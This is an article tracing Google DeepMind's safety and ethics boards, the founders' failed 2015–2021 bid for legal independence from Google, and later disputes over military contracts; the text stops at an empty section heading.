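# Google DeepMind's safety councils and its failed attempt to become independent of Google

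## The 2014 sale to Google and the promised ethics board

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory in London, founded in 2010 by Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Hassabis was a chess prodigy who became a games designer and then a neuroscientist. He had met Legg, a New Zealand researcher, at University College London, and Suleyman was a friend from his school days. Google bought the company in January 2014. In April 2023 Google merged it with its Google Brain research group to form Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models.

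The founders set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do at least the intellectual tasks that people typically can. They thought it might help cure diseases and run economies better, but also that it might escape human control or give enormous power to whoever owned it. According to Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, *The Infinity Machine*, quoted at length in a *Book review* on the forum LessWrong, Hassabis's idea of a safe route was for one elite group of scientists to build the technology in seclusion, with no rivals to hurry them. Such a project would also have no rivals to check it, which made the question of who controlled it more important.

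Press reports of the sale price ranged from $400 million to about $650 million. Accounts also differ on how badly DeepMind needed the money. Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google* (2019), an article for the Economist's magazine 1843 based on 25 mostly anonymous sources, that Hassabis had plenty of cash when he sold and planned to pay for research by designing games. Mallaby writes that money was getting tight, that Peter Thiel, the main early backer, had stopped investing by late 2012, and that Hassabis disliked fundraising. The difference matters a little because a founder who doesn't need to sell can demand terms. Facebook offered more than Google, and Elon Musk also tried to buy the company, but Google could credibly promise the computing power. Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating and came away with an ethics board, a promise about military use, and an understanding that DeepMind would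 run as a separate entity.

### Who decides at Alphabet

In 2015 Google reorganised itself under a holding company, Alphabet, which owns Google and, through it, DeepMind. Hassabis reports to Sundar Pichai, who is now chief executive of both Google and Alphabet. Pichai answers to Alphabet's board, which shareholders elect.

However, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of Alphabet's votes with about 11% of its voting shares. They own most of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, while Class A shares carry one. Alphabet's annual proxy statement (Alphabet, 2026) put Page at 27.4% of the votes and Brin at 25.3% on 6 April 2026, a combined 52.7%. If they act together, they can decide who sits on the board. Pichai's own shares carry less than 1% of the votes.

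The board has a formal duty to oversee risk across the group, and in October 2025 it added a Risk and Compliance Committee to share the work. But those same votes elect the directors. A body that is supposed to restrain Alphabet's leaders can therefore act only with their permission, unless something outside their control, such as a contract, a separate company or a law, gives it power.

DeepMind and Google have set up or promised many such bodies since 2014. Useful points of comparison are who appoints their members, what the company must tell those members, and whether the members can stop a decision that Google's or Alphabet's leaders want (binding power) or only advise on it.

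### The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement

Google did not announce the ethics board. The press learned of it with the news of the sale, and people soon began guessing at its purpose. In *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, Lin and Selinger (2014) asked what could worry DeepMind so much that it had insisted on a board, and noted that Google had bought seven robotics companies the previous December. Later that year, 9to5Google reported, based on a profile in MIT Technology Review, that Demis Hassabis was setting up the board (*DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google*).

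The board apparently existed by 2016, when *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* described an internal group of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople, whose names Hassabis expected to disclose "shortly". He said that DeepMind's engineers did not yet need ethics advice when planning experiments, and that he was working on a second, external board for several companies to share. In January 2017 the Guardian reported that it had repeatedly asked DeepMind and Google who was on the board, without getting an answer. The names were still secret two years later.

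Hodson is nearly the only source on the board's powers. A person familiar with the transaction told him that in the year before the sale, the two companies signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers had drafted. According to this person, the agreement gave the Ethics Board control of any core AGI technology DeepMind might create, so that Google could not take it over unilaterally. The person also said that the agreement had solid legal backing and was not a cosmetic concession. A second source, close to both companies, said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the agreement. Neither company has published it, and Hodson's account rests entirely on unnamed sources.

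If those sources are right, the board had a great deal of power on paper, since it could keep AGI out of Google's hands altogether. But AGI did not exist, and Hodson does not report that the board had any say over the products, cloud contracts and research that Google would get from DeepMind in the meantime. Hodson also does not explain who would decide whether a system counted as AGI, or what Google had to tell the board's members. The only reported detail about appointments is the founders' three seats.

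Enforcement also looks doubtful, because one party to the contract bought the other. A sole owner can normally replace a subsidiary's directors, and the new directors can agree to amend or drop a contract with the parent unless someone outside both companies holds rights under it. Hodson doesn't mention anyone who does. The founders may have seen this weakness, since from 2015 they were asking for a separate legal structure, at one stage with a board of three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents.

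### The meeting at SpaceX

In August 2015 a group that included outsiders met at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, to discuss the safety of DeepMind's work. In his 2023 biography of Musk, Walter Isaacson lists Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman among the attendees. He describes it as the first and only meeting of a "safety council" that Page had agreed to create, with Musk as a member.

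Nobody has reported a decision from the meeting. According to Isaacson, Musk left convinced that the council was a sham. That December, he and Hoffman helped back OpenAI, a new laboratory that competed directly with DeepMind. Hassabis was furious. In a passage quoted in the *Book review*, Mallaby writes that DeepMind had invited the two men in good faith, and that they had listened to its plans and then used what they heard against it.

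Musk was an odd choice of overseer. He had tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014 and, according to Mallaby, was still bitter a year later that it had turned him down. Once he had a rival laboratory, the council could hardly continue, because briefing its members properly would have meant briefing a competitor. Outside overseers who know enough about AI to be useful often have interests in it, and the founders apparently had no rule for handling such conflicts.

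The sources don't make clear whether this was the board in the contract. The reviewer describes the SpaceX gathering as a DeepMind safety board meeting and Isaacson refers to a council, but neither connects it with the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. Hodson, writing more than three years after OpenAI's launch, describes the contractual board as still operating. There may have been only one board, which lost its outside members. Or the SpaceX group may have been a first attempt at the external board that Hassabis was still hoping to convene in 2016, and the internal board continued without it.

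### The promise about weapons and surveillance

The remaining condition of the sale limited how Google could use DeepMind's technology, and its outcome is public. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026), an essay by Alex Turner, a former research scientist at the laboratory, quotes Hassabis as saying the acquisition terms specified that "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025) words the promise slightly differently, as a ban on use for military or weapons purposes. Without the text of the clause, it is impossible to tell how far it reached or whether it had an end date.

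Google made a broader commitment in 2018. After thousands of its employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google gave up the contract. It then published its AI Principles, which listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Turner's longer essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), credits this list with Google's decision in 2018 to drop a bid for a $10 billion contract. DeepMind, Hassabis and Legg also signed a public pledge that year to neither take part in nor support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, as did Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist.

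Google's cloud business strained these promises well before they were withdrawn. Google sells computing and AI services to the Israeli government under a contract called Project Nimbus. In May 2024, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking their leaders to investigate military use of the technology, cut off military customers and set up a new governance body to prevent such use. Google replied that Nimbus was not aimed at sensitive military work, and it kept the contract.

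On 4 February 2025 Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. Google replaced the list with a general test, which its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) describes as pursuing AI where the likely overall benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". According to the report, Google made the change because AI had become a general-purpose technology since 2018, with billions of daily users, and because governments and standards bodies had developed their own frameworks.

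Hassabis was more direct in an interview for Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He argued that Google's abstention achieved less than it once had because capable models, including Chinese and open-source ones, were now widely available. He also thought that democratic values were under threat and that Google had a duty to help where it was well placed, such as in defending against cyber and biological attacks. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons. He said that Google's values had not changed and that it had "the right committees" to weigh hard cases.

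The first part of that is a serious argument, but the reassurance about committees is weaker. Anyone can check a company's conduct against a ban on weapons work, whereas the result of a weighing test depends on who does the weighing. Turner objects that a principle should bind a company in advance, so that the company cannot later persuade itself to abandon it. The change also gave a looser standard to Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, the internal group that reviews projects against the Principles.

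In 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. Inside Google DeepMind, Turner wrote a 25-page counter-proposal that included contract language and a review body to advise on such deals. The body could not have vetoed a deal, but Google would have had to tell its AI staff each year about any cases in which it had overridden the body's advice. Hassabis passed the document to senior policy staff, but Turner never received their assessment. On 27 April more than 600 employees, over 20 of them directors or vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse classified work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They also wanted a permanent ethics board that included employees, Quartz (2026) reported.

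Google still signed the agreement, which lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. The agreement includes wording against autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, but *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) quotes another clause under which Google cannot "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, reads the reported terms as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use. Other experts in the article consider the limits on weapons and surveillance unenforceable.

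Google gave little explanation. It described the deal as an amendment to an existing contract and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. Nolan adds that Google could argue that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and others had accepted similar language, and that Anthropic's treatment showed the possible consequences of refusing. On 1 May the US Department of War named Google among eight companies with agreements on AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

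However, Google also stopped bidding for a drone contract, and Turner, who has no reason to flatter the company, takes this as a sign that its ethics review can sometimes block a project. But he argues that such a review works only when reviewers can see what the customer intends. Under an "any lawful use" contract on a classified network, the Pentagon does not have to tell Google what it does with Gemini, so no later decision comes up for review.

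Turner left on 9 June. Dean had left by August, though no public information connects his departure with the deal. In October the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

Other staff turned to labour law. In May, members of the Communication Workers Union at Google DeepMind voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition, according to Nolan (2026) in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. They want Google to restore its pledge on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics oversight body, and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. Google pointed out that the vote had not been open to all employees, and said it valued constructive dialogue. Talks went badly, and on 12 November two unions asked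 the Central Arbitration Committee, which settles British union recognition disputes, to trigger a ballot, according to WIRED reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith throughout. The vote had not yet been held when Steinhorn (2026) spoke to organisers for *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, an article dated 1 December.

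## The attempt to make DeepMind legally independent, 2015 to 2021

The 2014 contract left Google as DeepMind's sole shareholder. From 2015 the founders tried to change that by negotiating to move DeepMind into a separate legal entity with its own board. The negotiation was code-named Project Mario. Two journalists have reconstructed most of it from insiders' accounts. Mallaby gives the most detail on the early years, in a chapter of *The Infinity Machine* that the magazine Colossus published in March 2026. Parmy Olson first reported the outcome in the Wall Street Journal in 2021, then wrote *Supremacy*, a book about DeepMind and OpenAI. They disagree about some dates and the order of events.

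### The offer and the first term sheet

When Google reorganised itself as Alphabet, it planned to run some of its ventures as separate companies alongside Google, as it did with Waymo, which makes self-driving cars, and Verily, a life sciences business. Google's leaders told DeepMind's founders that DeepMind could also become a separate company. According to Olson (2025), in *Dominavimas*, the Lithuanian edition of her book, DeepMind would have reported its own profits and losses, so Suleyman set up a division called Applied to show that its research could earn money. Another team of about 20 researchers worked on improving Google's own products, including YouTube's recommendations and the targeting of adverts. A source who knew the contracts told Olson that Google had agreed to give DeepMind half of the money these improvements generated. The work made DeepMind look more like a business,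 but it also gave Google a reason to keep DeepMind.

In Mallaby's account, the offer included a board of three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. Larry Page, then Alphabet's chief executive, agreed a term sheet with the founders in 2016. A term sheet lists the main points of a deal before lawyers draft the contract and is usually not binding.

Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive in 2015, objected that AI was central to Google's products. According to Olson, executives told the founders that DeepMind had become too important to Google's business to be an Alphabet company after all. As a compromise, the executives suggested a partial separation in which Alphabet would keep some ownership and trustees would oversee the development of superintelligence.

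As a fallback, the founders also prepared to fund an independent DeepMind with $5 billion in pledges from outside backers. Reid Hoffman, who had by then helped fund OpenAI, pledged $1 billion.

Even $5 billion would have run out in the fifth year if DeepMind's losses had continued to grow from 2019 at their previous rate of about 30% a year. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, by Hodson's figures, and £477 million (about $660 million) in 2019, according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. It might also have lost its main customer, the other Alphabet companies, which it billed £54 million for services in 2017.

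### What a global interest company would have changed

An ordinary British company is limited by shares. The shareholders own it, and their shares normally carry votes and a claim on its profits. A company limited by guarantee, a form often used by charities and clubs, has no shares. Its members, called guarantors, each promise to pay a fixed sum, which can be as little as £1, if the company cannot pay its debts. Company Law Club's *Companies Limited by Guarantee* explains that most such companies keep their profits or spend them on other purposes instead of distributing them to members.

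DeepMind's founders wanted to go further and create a new type of company, which they called a global interest company. It would have had no profit-taking shareholders, and a charter would have bound it to its mission. Olson compared it to a non-governmental organisation or a UN body in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *The Race for AI Supremacy*. Alphabet would have received an exclusive licence to use DeepMind's inventions in Google's products. DeepMind would have devoted most of its staff and money to problems such as drug discovery, health care and climate change.

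The licence was an important part of the plan because DeepMind would have had to control its technology in order to license it to Google. DeepMind would have become Google's supplier instead of its property. But an exclusive licence would have stopped DeepMind from selling the same rights to Google's competitors, so it would still have depended heavily on Google.

It is harder to tell how much of DeepMind Google would still have owned. Olson writes that the founders told staff the new DeepMind would be a nonprofit in which Google would hold some of the shares. A company limited by guarantee has no shares, so the founders must have had another legal form in mind, or perhaps a combination of two companies.

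A guarantee company has no shareholders, but its members can still control it, because under British law they can normally dismiss a director by a simple majority vote. If Google had been the only member, it would have given up its claim to dividends but kept its power over the board. The choice of members therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of legal form.

### Counting votes on the 3-3-3 board

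According to Olson, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman would have represented DeepMind on the nine-seat board. The other six seats would have gone to Page, Sergey Brin, Pichai and three independent commercial directors. The board would have run the company and decided by majority vote.

A majority of the nine votes is five, so if DeepMind's three directors vote together and Alphabet's three do the same, either side needs two of the three independents to win. This constrains Google more than sole ownership does, and it constrains DeepMind to the same degree.

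If one independent director abstained and the other two split, the board would tie four to four and the motion would fail. A tie would block Google if it needed the board's consent before using a new system, but would let Google carry on if its licence already covered the system and DeepMind's directors were trying to take that right away. Olson doesn't say which kind of rule the founders had in mind.

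The calculation also assumes that both blocs hold together. Suleyman left DeepMind's management and by 2020 was working for Google. If he had kept his seat and voted with Alphabet, it would have had four votes and needed only one independent, while Hassabis and Legg would have needed all three.

The founders also planned a board of six independent trustees who would keep DeepMind to its social and ethical mission. Unlike the secret ethics board of 2014, it would have published its members' names and its decisions. The founders approached Barack Obama, Al Gore and a former head of the CIA, and a source told Olson that several candidates had agreed to serve. But Olson does not report that the trustees would have had any power to overrule the operating board. Without that power, a former president serving as a trustee could have embarrassed Google by criticizing it publicly, but could not have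 blocked the operating board's decisions.

Neither board would have protected DeepMind if Google had kept an owner's usual power to replace the directors. A charter can remove that power, but only if the owner cannot change the charter on its own.

Even with a board that Google couldn't control, DeepMind would have depended on Google's money and on Google's computers to train its systems. If the directors had refused to hand over a system, Google could have withheld the next payment or given DeepMind's computing time to its own researchers at Google Brain. The directors could have stood by their decision, but the laboratory would have shrunk. Independence would have required a large sum paid in advance, or a contract for money and computing that DeepMind could enforce in court.

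### Scotland and the second term sheet

In mid-2017 Hassabis and Suleyman took DeepMind's staff, more than 300 people, to a hotel in Scotland and announced the plan. Mallaby dates this to June and Olson to May, shortly after DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the world's top Go player in China. The founders said the separation would be complete by September. People who were there told Olson the staff loved the idea, because they would keep the pay and perks of a technology company while working for humanity.

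The founders told everyone to keep the plan secret, which was odd because Google had supposedly agreed to it. Staff sometimes used the code word "watermelon" or switched to encrypted apps such as Signal, and some managers advised them not to discuss the plan on Gmail, which Google runs.

Google replied with a draft marked up with its proposed changes. September passed without a separation. Hassabis and other managers kept telling staff that it was six months away, but each time six months passed and it didn't happen. Engineers began to doubt that it ever would.

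Some of the delay was probably DeepMind's own fault. Suleyman wanted legally binding rules on what Google could do with the technology, but according to Olson neither he nor the other leaders could say how they would work. For example, nobody had a clear answer on whether DeepMind could sue if Google put one of its systems to military use. The leadership asked staff to draft rules against using the technology for bad purposes, but nobody could define which purposes were bad. DeepMind had also said in 2017 that its small ethics research team would grow to 25 people within a year. It reached only about 15, which one former manager blamed on the leadership's preoccupation with leaving Google.

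Mallaby reports a second term sheet in 2018, under which Google would give DeepMind $15 billion over ten years. Olson reports the same sum but dates it before the Scottish trip. She adds that Pichai signed the document and that Hassabis proudly mentioned it to colleagues as proof that Google was serious this time. Mallaby or Olson may have the date wrong, or Olson's sources may have confused the two term sheets.

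The offer was generous in either case, since an average of $1.5 billion a year would have been more than double DeepMind's loss in 2019. But the term sheet was not binding, and because Google was to pay the money over a decade, it would have had many chances to reconsider.

Google's other actions were less encouraging. In November 2018 it absorbed DeepMind's health division into its own, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. A source close to the company also told Hodson that Alphabet had delayed by two years the dates on which the founders could leave with their full payment from the 2014 sale. This made it more expensive for them to leave during the talks.

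### The end of the talks

Mallaby's chapter has little on the period from 2019 to 2021. Page stepped down as Alphabet's chief executive in December 2019, and Pichai took over while remaining chief executive of Google. In a 2024 interview with the podcast Keen On America, Olson said that Page had trusted Hassabis and given DeepMind a lot of freedom, and that Hassabis lost this connection to the company's leadership when Page left. During the Covid pandemic, she said, Google's executives told Hassabis that they would not let DeepMind go and would bring it closer to Google. She assumed the message came from Pichai but did not know.

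Hassabis told DeepMind's staff on a video call in April 2021 that the attempt had failed, Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal the following month. According to her report, Google had argued that a nonprofit-style structure did not make sense when it had put so much money into DeepMind. Olson told Keen in a 2024 interview that the vast majority of the staff were very disappointed.

Hassabis also said on the call that an ethics board would review DeepMind's research and its applications. The board was Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly the company's highest review body, and most of its members were senior Google executives. Fudzilla's *Google calls off DeepMind talks* adds that Suleyman already sat on it as a Google employee and that DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, was about to join.

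Compared with the 3-3-3 board, this was close to a complete defeat for DeepMind. It went from a proposed third of the votes, with independents holding the deciding votes, to a seat or two among executives whose careers depended on Google. The council may well have been able to stop an ordinary product or research project, but it is difficult to see how it could have stopped something Pichai wanted.

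DeepMind told The Verge that it had explored different structures over the years and that it continued to have "both operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support". This is compatible with everything Olson reported. Operational autonomy means that DeepMind could choose its own research and run its own laboratory. DeepMind did not say who would control the results, which was what the founders had been negotiating over.

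The Wall Street Journal report did not mention what had happened to the ethics board from 2014. Olson later told Keen that it "never actually happened", which contradicts Hodson's sources. Perhaps it existed formally but did very little.

### Why Google kept control

Google's commercial interest is the explanation that best fits the timing. Its leaders were most willing to let DeepMind go in 2015 and 2016, when the laboratory was known mainly for playing games and cost a lot of money. They became less willing as AI spread through Google's products. Olson argues that DeepMind's successes hurt its bid for independence, because AlphaGo's fame made the company more valuable to Alphabet.

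However, the exclusive licence was meant to protect that interest, and Google still refused. Pichai might reasonably have thought a licence too weak. He would have been relying for the technology he considered most important on an outside supplier whose board could vote against him and whose charter put humanity ahead of Google's customers. He would have struggled to justify paying $15 billion for that arrangement to shareholders.

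Google could refuse because the founders had little to bargain with. It owned DeepMind's intellectual property and held the staff's employment contracts. Hoffman's billion could have helped start a new laboratory, but it could not buy the existing one if Google didn't want to sell. The founders' best threat was to resign and take people with them. Hodson thought in 2019 that this gave Hassabis considerable power, since many researchers felt more loyal to him than to Google, and Google would rather have them at DeepMind than at Facebook or Apple. But anyone who resigned would have had to leave their code behind and find computing power elsewhere.

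When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, the deal left OpenAI's nonprofit board to decide when AGI had arrived, at which point Microsoft's rights to new technology would end. Microsoft did not own OpenAI, which could still refuse the deal, whereas DeepMind's founders were trying to regain some control after selling the whole company to Google.

Distrust of independent directors may also have contributed to the end of the talks. The SpaceX meeting had already shown what could go wrong when outsiders learned DeepMind's plans, and a board with the deciding votes would have needed to know far more. Former politicians would have been less likely to start a rival laboratory, but they would also have known less about AI. Distrust seems a weaker explanation than the other two, because if Google's only worry had been the choice of directors, it could have asked to approve them and the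 talks could have continued.

The record is consistent with Google never having intended to let DeepMind become independent, but doesn't prove it. Six years of negotiation kept the founders and their researchers in place while DeepMind became more valuable, and the non-binding term sheet committed Google to nothing. But Page seems to have been sincere, and Google may have changed its mind because DeepMind's growing value made independence a larger concession.

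Olson also asks whether the founders mainly wanted to prevent misuse or to keep control for themselves, given that they had no clear, enforceable limits on weapons to put in the licence. Some employees thought the founders were naive to expect Google to pay for AGI and then let someone else control it. Still, Olson told Hendrix that she saw no Machiavellian intent in Hassabis, and that the cost of building AI may have made the outcome inevitable.

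### Influence from inside

According to Mallaby, Hassabis and Suleyman both came to see the effort as futile and to believe that influence from inside the company works better. The change of mind was especially large for Suleyman, who, according to the *Book review*, had been the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for a safety board.

They have a case, because years of legal drafting produced no binding power, while staying at Google put Hassabis in charge of its main AI research when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023. By late 2024 Olson was calling him one of the most powerful people at Google, and former executives had told her that he might become its next chief executive. Someone in that position hears about decisions early and can shape them in ways not open to an outside director who sees a few papers before each meeting.

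But such influence lasts only as long as the person keeps the job and is willing to use it. DeepMind had already relied on a well-placed friend, Page, and lost his protection when he stepped down. Suleyman, who sat on the review council in 2021, left Google in 2022. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become Google DeepMind's chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

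The Pentagon deal earlier that year tested whether insiders would use their influence. More than 250 Google DeepMind employees petitioned Jeff Dean, then chief scientist, to fight for restrictions. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner writes that Dean spoke out against government abuse of AI and signed a legal brief in support of Anthropic. Turner believes that Dean could also have stopped Google's deal by threatening to leave, and that he chose not to. Turner may be overestimating what one resignation threat could achieve, but a director with a vote would not have had to risk his job to try to stop the deal.

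## The outside panels: DeepMind Health's reviewers and Google's ATEAC

While DeepMind's founders were negotiating for independent seats on a new board, DeepMind and Google also tried the more modest step of having panels of outsiders look at the work and give an opinion. DeepMind set one up for its health division in 2016. Google announced another, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), on 26 March 2019 and cancelled it nine days later.

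DeepMind Ethics and Society, a research unit with outside fellows, opened in 2017 to study the social effects of AI. Unlike the two panels, it was not responsible for reviewing DeepMind's products or Google's policies.

### Nine reviewers for DeepMind Health

DeepMind Health's main product was Streams, a phone app that alerts doctors and nurses when a patient's blood tests point to acute kidney injury. Streams used a standard NHS formula and contained no AI, but to build it DeepMind obtained the records of 1.6 million patients from the Royal Free, a London hospital trust. In February 2016, Mustafa Suleyman, who led the division, announced both the division and an Independent Review Panel. The panel's nine members included Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal The Lancet, and Mike Bracken, who had run the British government's digital service. Julian Huppert, a former MP, chaired it.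 Suleyman wrote that he had known none of the members beforehand and had looked for people who would "yell at us".

The DeepMind Health panel's members had unusual freedom. According to the panel's first annual report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017), they signed no non-disclosure agreement and could speak freely to the press. They set their own agenda and had £50,000 a year from DeepMind, which they could spend on outside experts without asking permission. They met about four times a year, and their only obligation was to publish an annual report. In comments published by the Science Media Centre, the director of the Royal Statistical Society urged other companies to copy the model.

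The reviewers had no vote, though, and DeepMind was free to ignore their conclusions. DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers* (2017), the company's reply to the first report, describes them as empowered to ask any question, explore any area and reach their own conclusions.

Access didn't guarantee that the reviewers understood DeepMind's work, either. After the press briefing on the first report, DeepMind contacted Quartz to say that Eileen Burbidge, an investor who had by then spent a year on the panel, might have been "misspeaking" and that Streams did not use AI.

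The campaign group medConfidential thought DeepMind was using the first report as an alibi. The day before the report came out, Britain's Information Commissioner had ruled that the Royal Free broke data protection law when it gave DeepMind patient details for testing Streams. The panel's lawyer had concluded that the hospital was responsible because DeepMind was only processing the data on its behalf. The Commissioner took the same view, so the panel was not inventing an excuse. But DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated the rules on patient data and failed to see that it was accountable to patients.

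### The 2018 report and the end of the panel

In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) found much progress. DeepMind had dealt with some minor security flaws and was still publishing its hospital contracts. Its work with patients and the public, which the panel had criticised a year earlier, had improved most. The panel still wanted a more diverse group of patient advisers, and it objected to DeepMind paying them in Marks & Spencer vouchers, which it thought disadvantaged the poorest. It was also waiting for a proper evaluation of whether Streams worked.

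The panel worried most about Alphabet. It asked how far DeepMind Health could protect itself if Alphabet told it to do something it had promised not to do, and how much a new chief executive could change. DeepMind's website promised that patient data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", yet a breast-screening project was going to use Google's cloud. The panel considered the cloud secure but wanted DeepMind to explain what the promise meant. It recommended that DeepMind Health publish its business model, specify what data could ever pass to the rest of Alphabet, and find ways to make its voluntary commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners. It also encouraged the division to entrench its separation from both Alphabet and DeepMind.

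DeepMind Health avoided the last point in its reply. The panel had asked about promises that were not legally binding, but King (2018), in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, promised more clarity about the "binding legal frameworks" behind DeepMind Health's hospital partnerships. King also said that it was still developing a business model. The reply does not mention Alphabet.

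Google took over the division five months later. News that the panel would close came out with the takeover announcement, according to BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*. Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App* reported that DeepMind had confirmed it was scrapping the panel, at least in its existing form. DeepMind said that the panel focused on Britain and was "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international business. That was a better reason to add members from other countries than to close the panel just as the takeover it had worried about was happening.

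The legal protections outlasted the panel, which could not prevent its own closure. DeepMind told Hodson that its hospital contracts would move to Google only with the hospitals' consent, and the Information Commissioner expected the measures from its audits to stay in place.

### Bracken, Huppert and Brin

Bracken quit in December 2017. Several people familiar with the matter told Hodson that he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than to oversight. He had asked Suleyman to give members the accountability and powers of non-executive directors, who sit on a company's board without running it day to day. By their account, Suleyman scoffed. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of the incident. The panel's 2018 report lists Bracken among three departing members but doesn't give his reasons.

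Huppert replied that the panel offered "more radical governance" than Bracken had expected, because members could speak openly and had no duty of confidentiality. His argument has some merit, since a non-executive director who loses a vote normally has to keep quiet or resign, whereas the reviewers could publish what they found. DeepMind improved its app and its dealings with patients after they did so.

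But DeepMind could make these changes easily. The following year, Jake Metcalf, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, said in MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* that companies are happy with ethics as the daily work of finding and reducing harms, but terrified of ethics as a judgement on whether a product should exist. The panel did well at the daily work, but publicity had no effect on who controlled the division.

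Bracken's remedy would probably not have achieved much more, since Google could have replaced the directors. The reviewers could have stopped the takeover only if they had a right that Google could not cancel, like the one the hospitals had in their contracts. DeepMind also controlled who joined the panel. Under rules agreed in 2018, reviewers served one-year terms and helped nominate new members, but DeepMind's head of applied AI made the final decision.

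Sergey Brin reportedly had the opposite complaint about outsiders, that they use such platforms for their own ends. The panel's 2018 report supports this a little, because it went some way beyond patient data. The panel drew up 12 principles for health technology companies, including paying a living wage and obeying the spirit of tax law, and made "no apology" for wanting other companies to raise their standards too.

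Most of the report, however, covers practical questions such as whether the app works with surgical gloves and whether nurses will start ignoring alerts if they get too many. The panel also defended DeepMind against suspicions of a hidden profit motive, and agreed to give it at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. People looking for a platform would probably have been less accommodating. The criticism Alphabet had most reason to dislike, about its own control, was well within the panel's job, and the takeover soon confirmed it. A collective report can't reveal each member's motives, but a much better example for Brin would have been the 2015 SpaceX meeting, after which two of the guests backed a rival laboratory.

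### Nine days of ATEAC

ATEAC had a wider subject and weaker terms. Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, announced it as a complement to the internal process for applying Google's AI Principles. In his post, Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, named eight members:

- Alessandro Acquisti, an economist who studies privacy
- Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician
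- De Kai, a researcher in language technology
- Dyan Gibbens, chief executive of the drone company Trumbull
- Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath
- Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank
- Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford
- William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state

ATEAC's members would meet four times in 2019, starting in April, to discuss problems such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google (2019) said they would provide "a diverse set of perspectives to inform our work", but gave them no right to approve or reject anything. Walker said at the launch that he wanted to see what agenda the members would set, according to a Reuters report in Slashdot's *Google Launches Global Council To Advise on AI and Tech Ethics*. Google itself planned to publish a summary of the discussions. DeepMind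 Health's reviewers had written their own reports and had a budget for outside experts, but Google announced nothing similar for ATEAC.

Most of the anger was about James. Employees objected to her positions on transgender people, immigration and climate change. Less than a year after the revolt over Project Maven, some also objected to Gibbens, whose company works for the defence industry. Common Dreams (2019) quoted Vox as saying Gibbens's appointment had reopened old divisions in the company.

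Acquisti withdrew on 30 March, saying the council was not "the right forum" for him to do such work. By the afternoon of 1 April, 855 Google employees and 143 other people had signed a public letter against James's appointment, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019). Someone at Google had defended her presence as "diversity of thought", which the letter called "a weaponization of the language of diversity" (reproduced in Boing Boing, 2019).

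The remaining members also came under pressure to leave. The Register (2019) reported that Floridi had not known who the other members would be. In a statement quoted in Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019), he called asking for James's advice "a grave error" and said he had recommended her removal, but he did not resign. Bryson also stayed and defended her decision by saying, "Believe it or not, I know worse about one of the other people."

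On 4 April Google told Vox that it was ending the council (*Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*, 2019). Segal (2019) counted 2,476 employees who had signed the petition by then. The council had not yet met when Google said in its statement that ATEAC could not function as Google wanted "in the current environment" and that the company was "going back to the drawing board".

### Who or what was to blame

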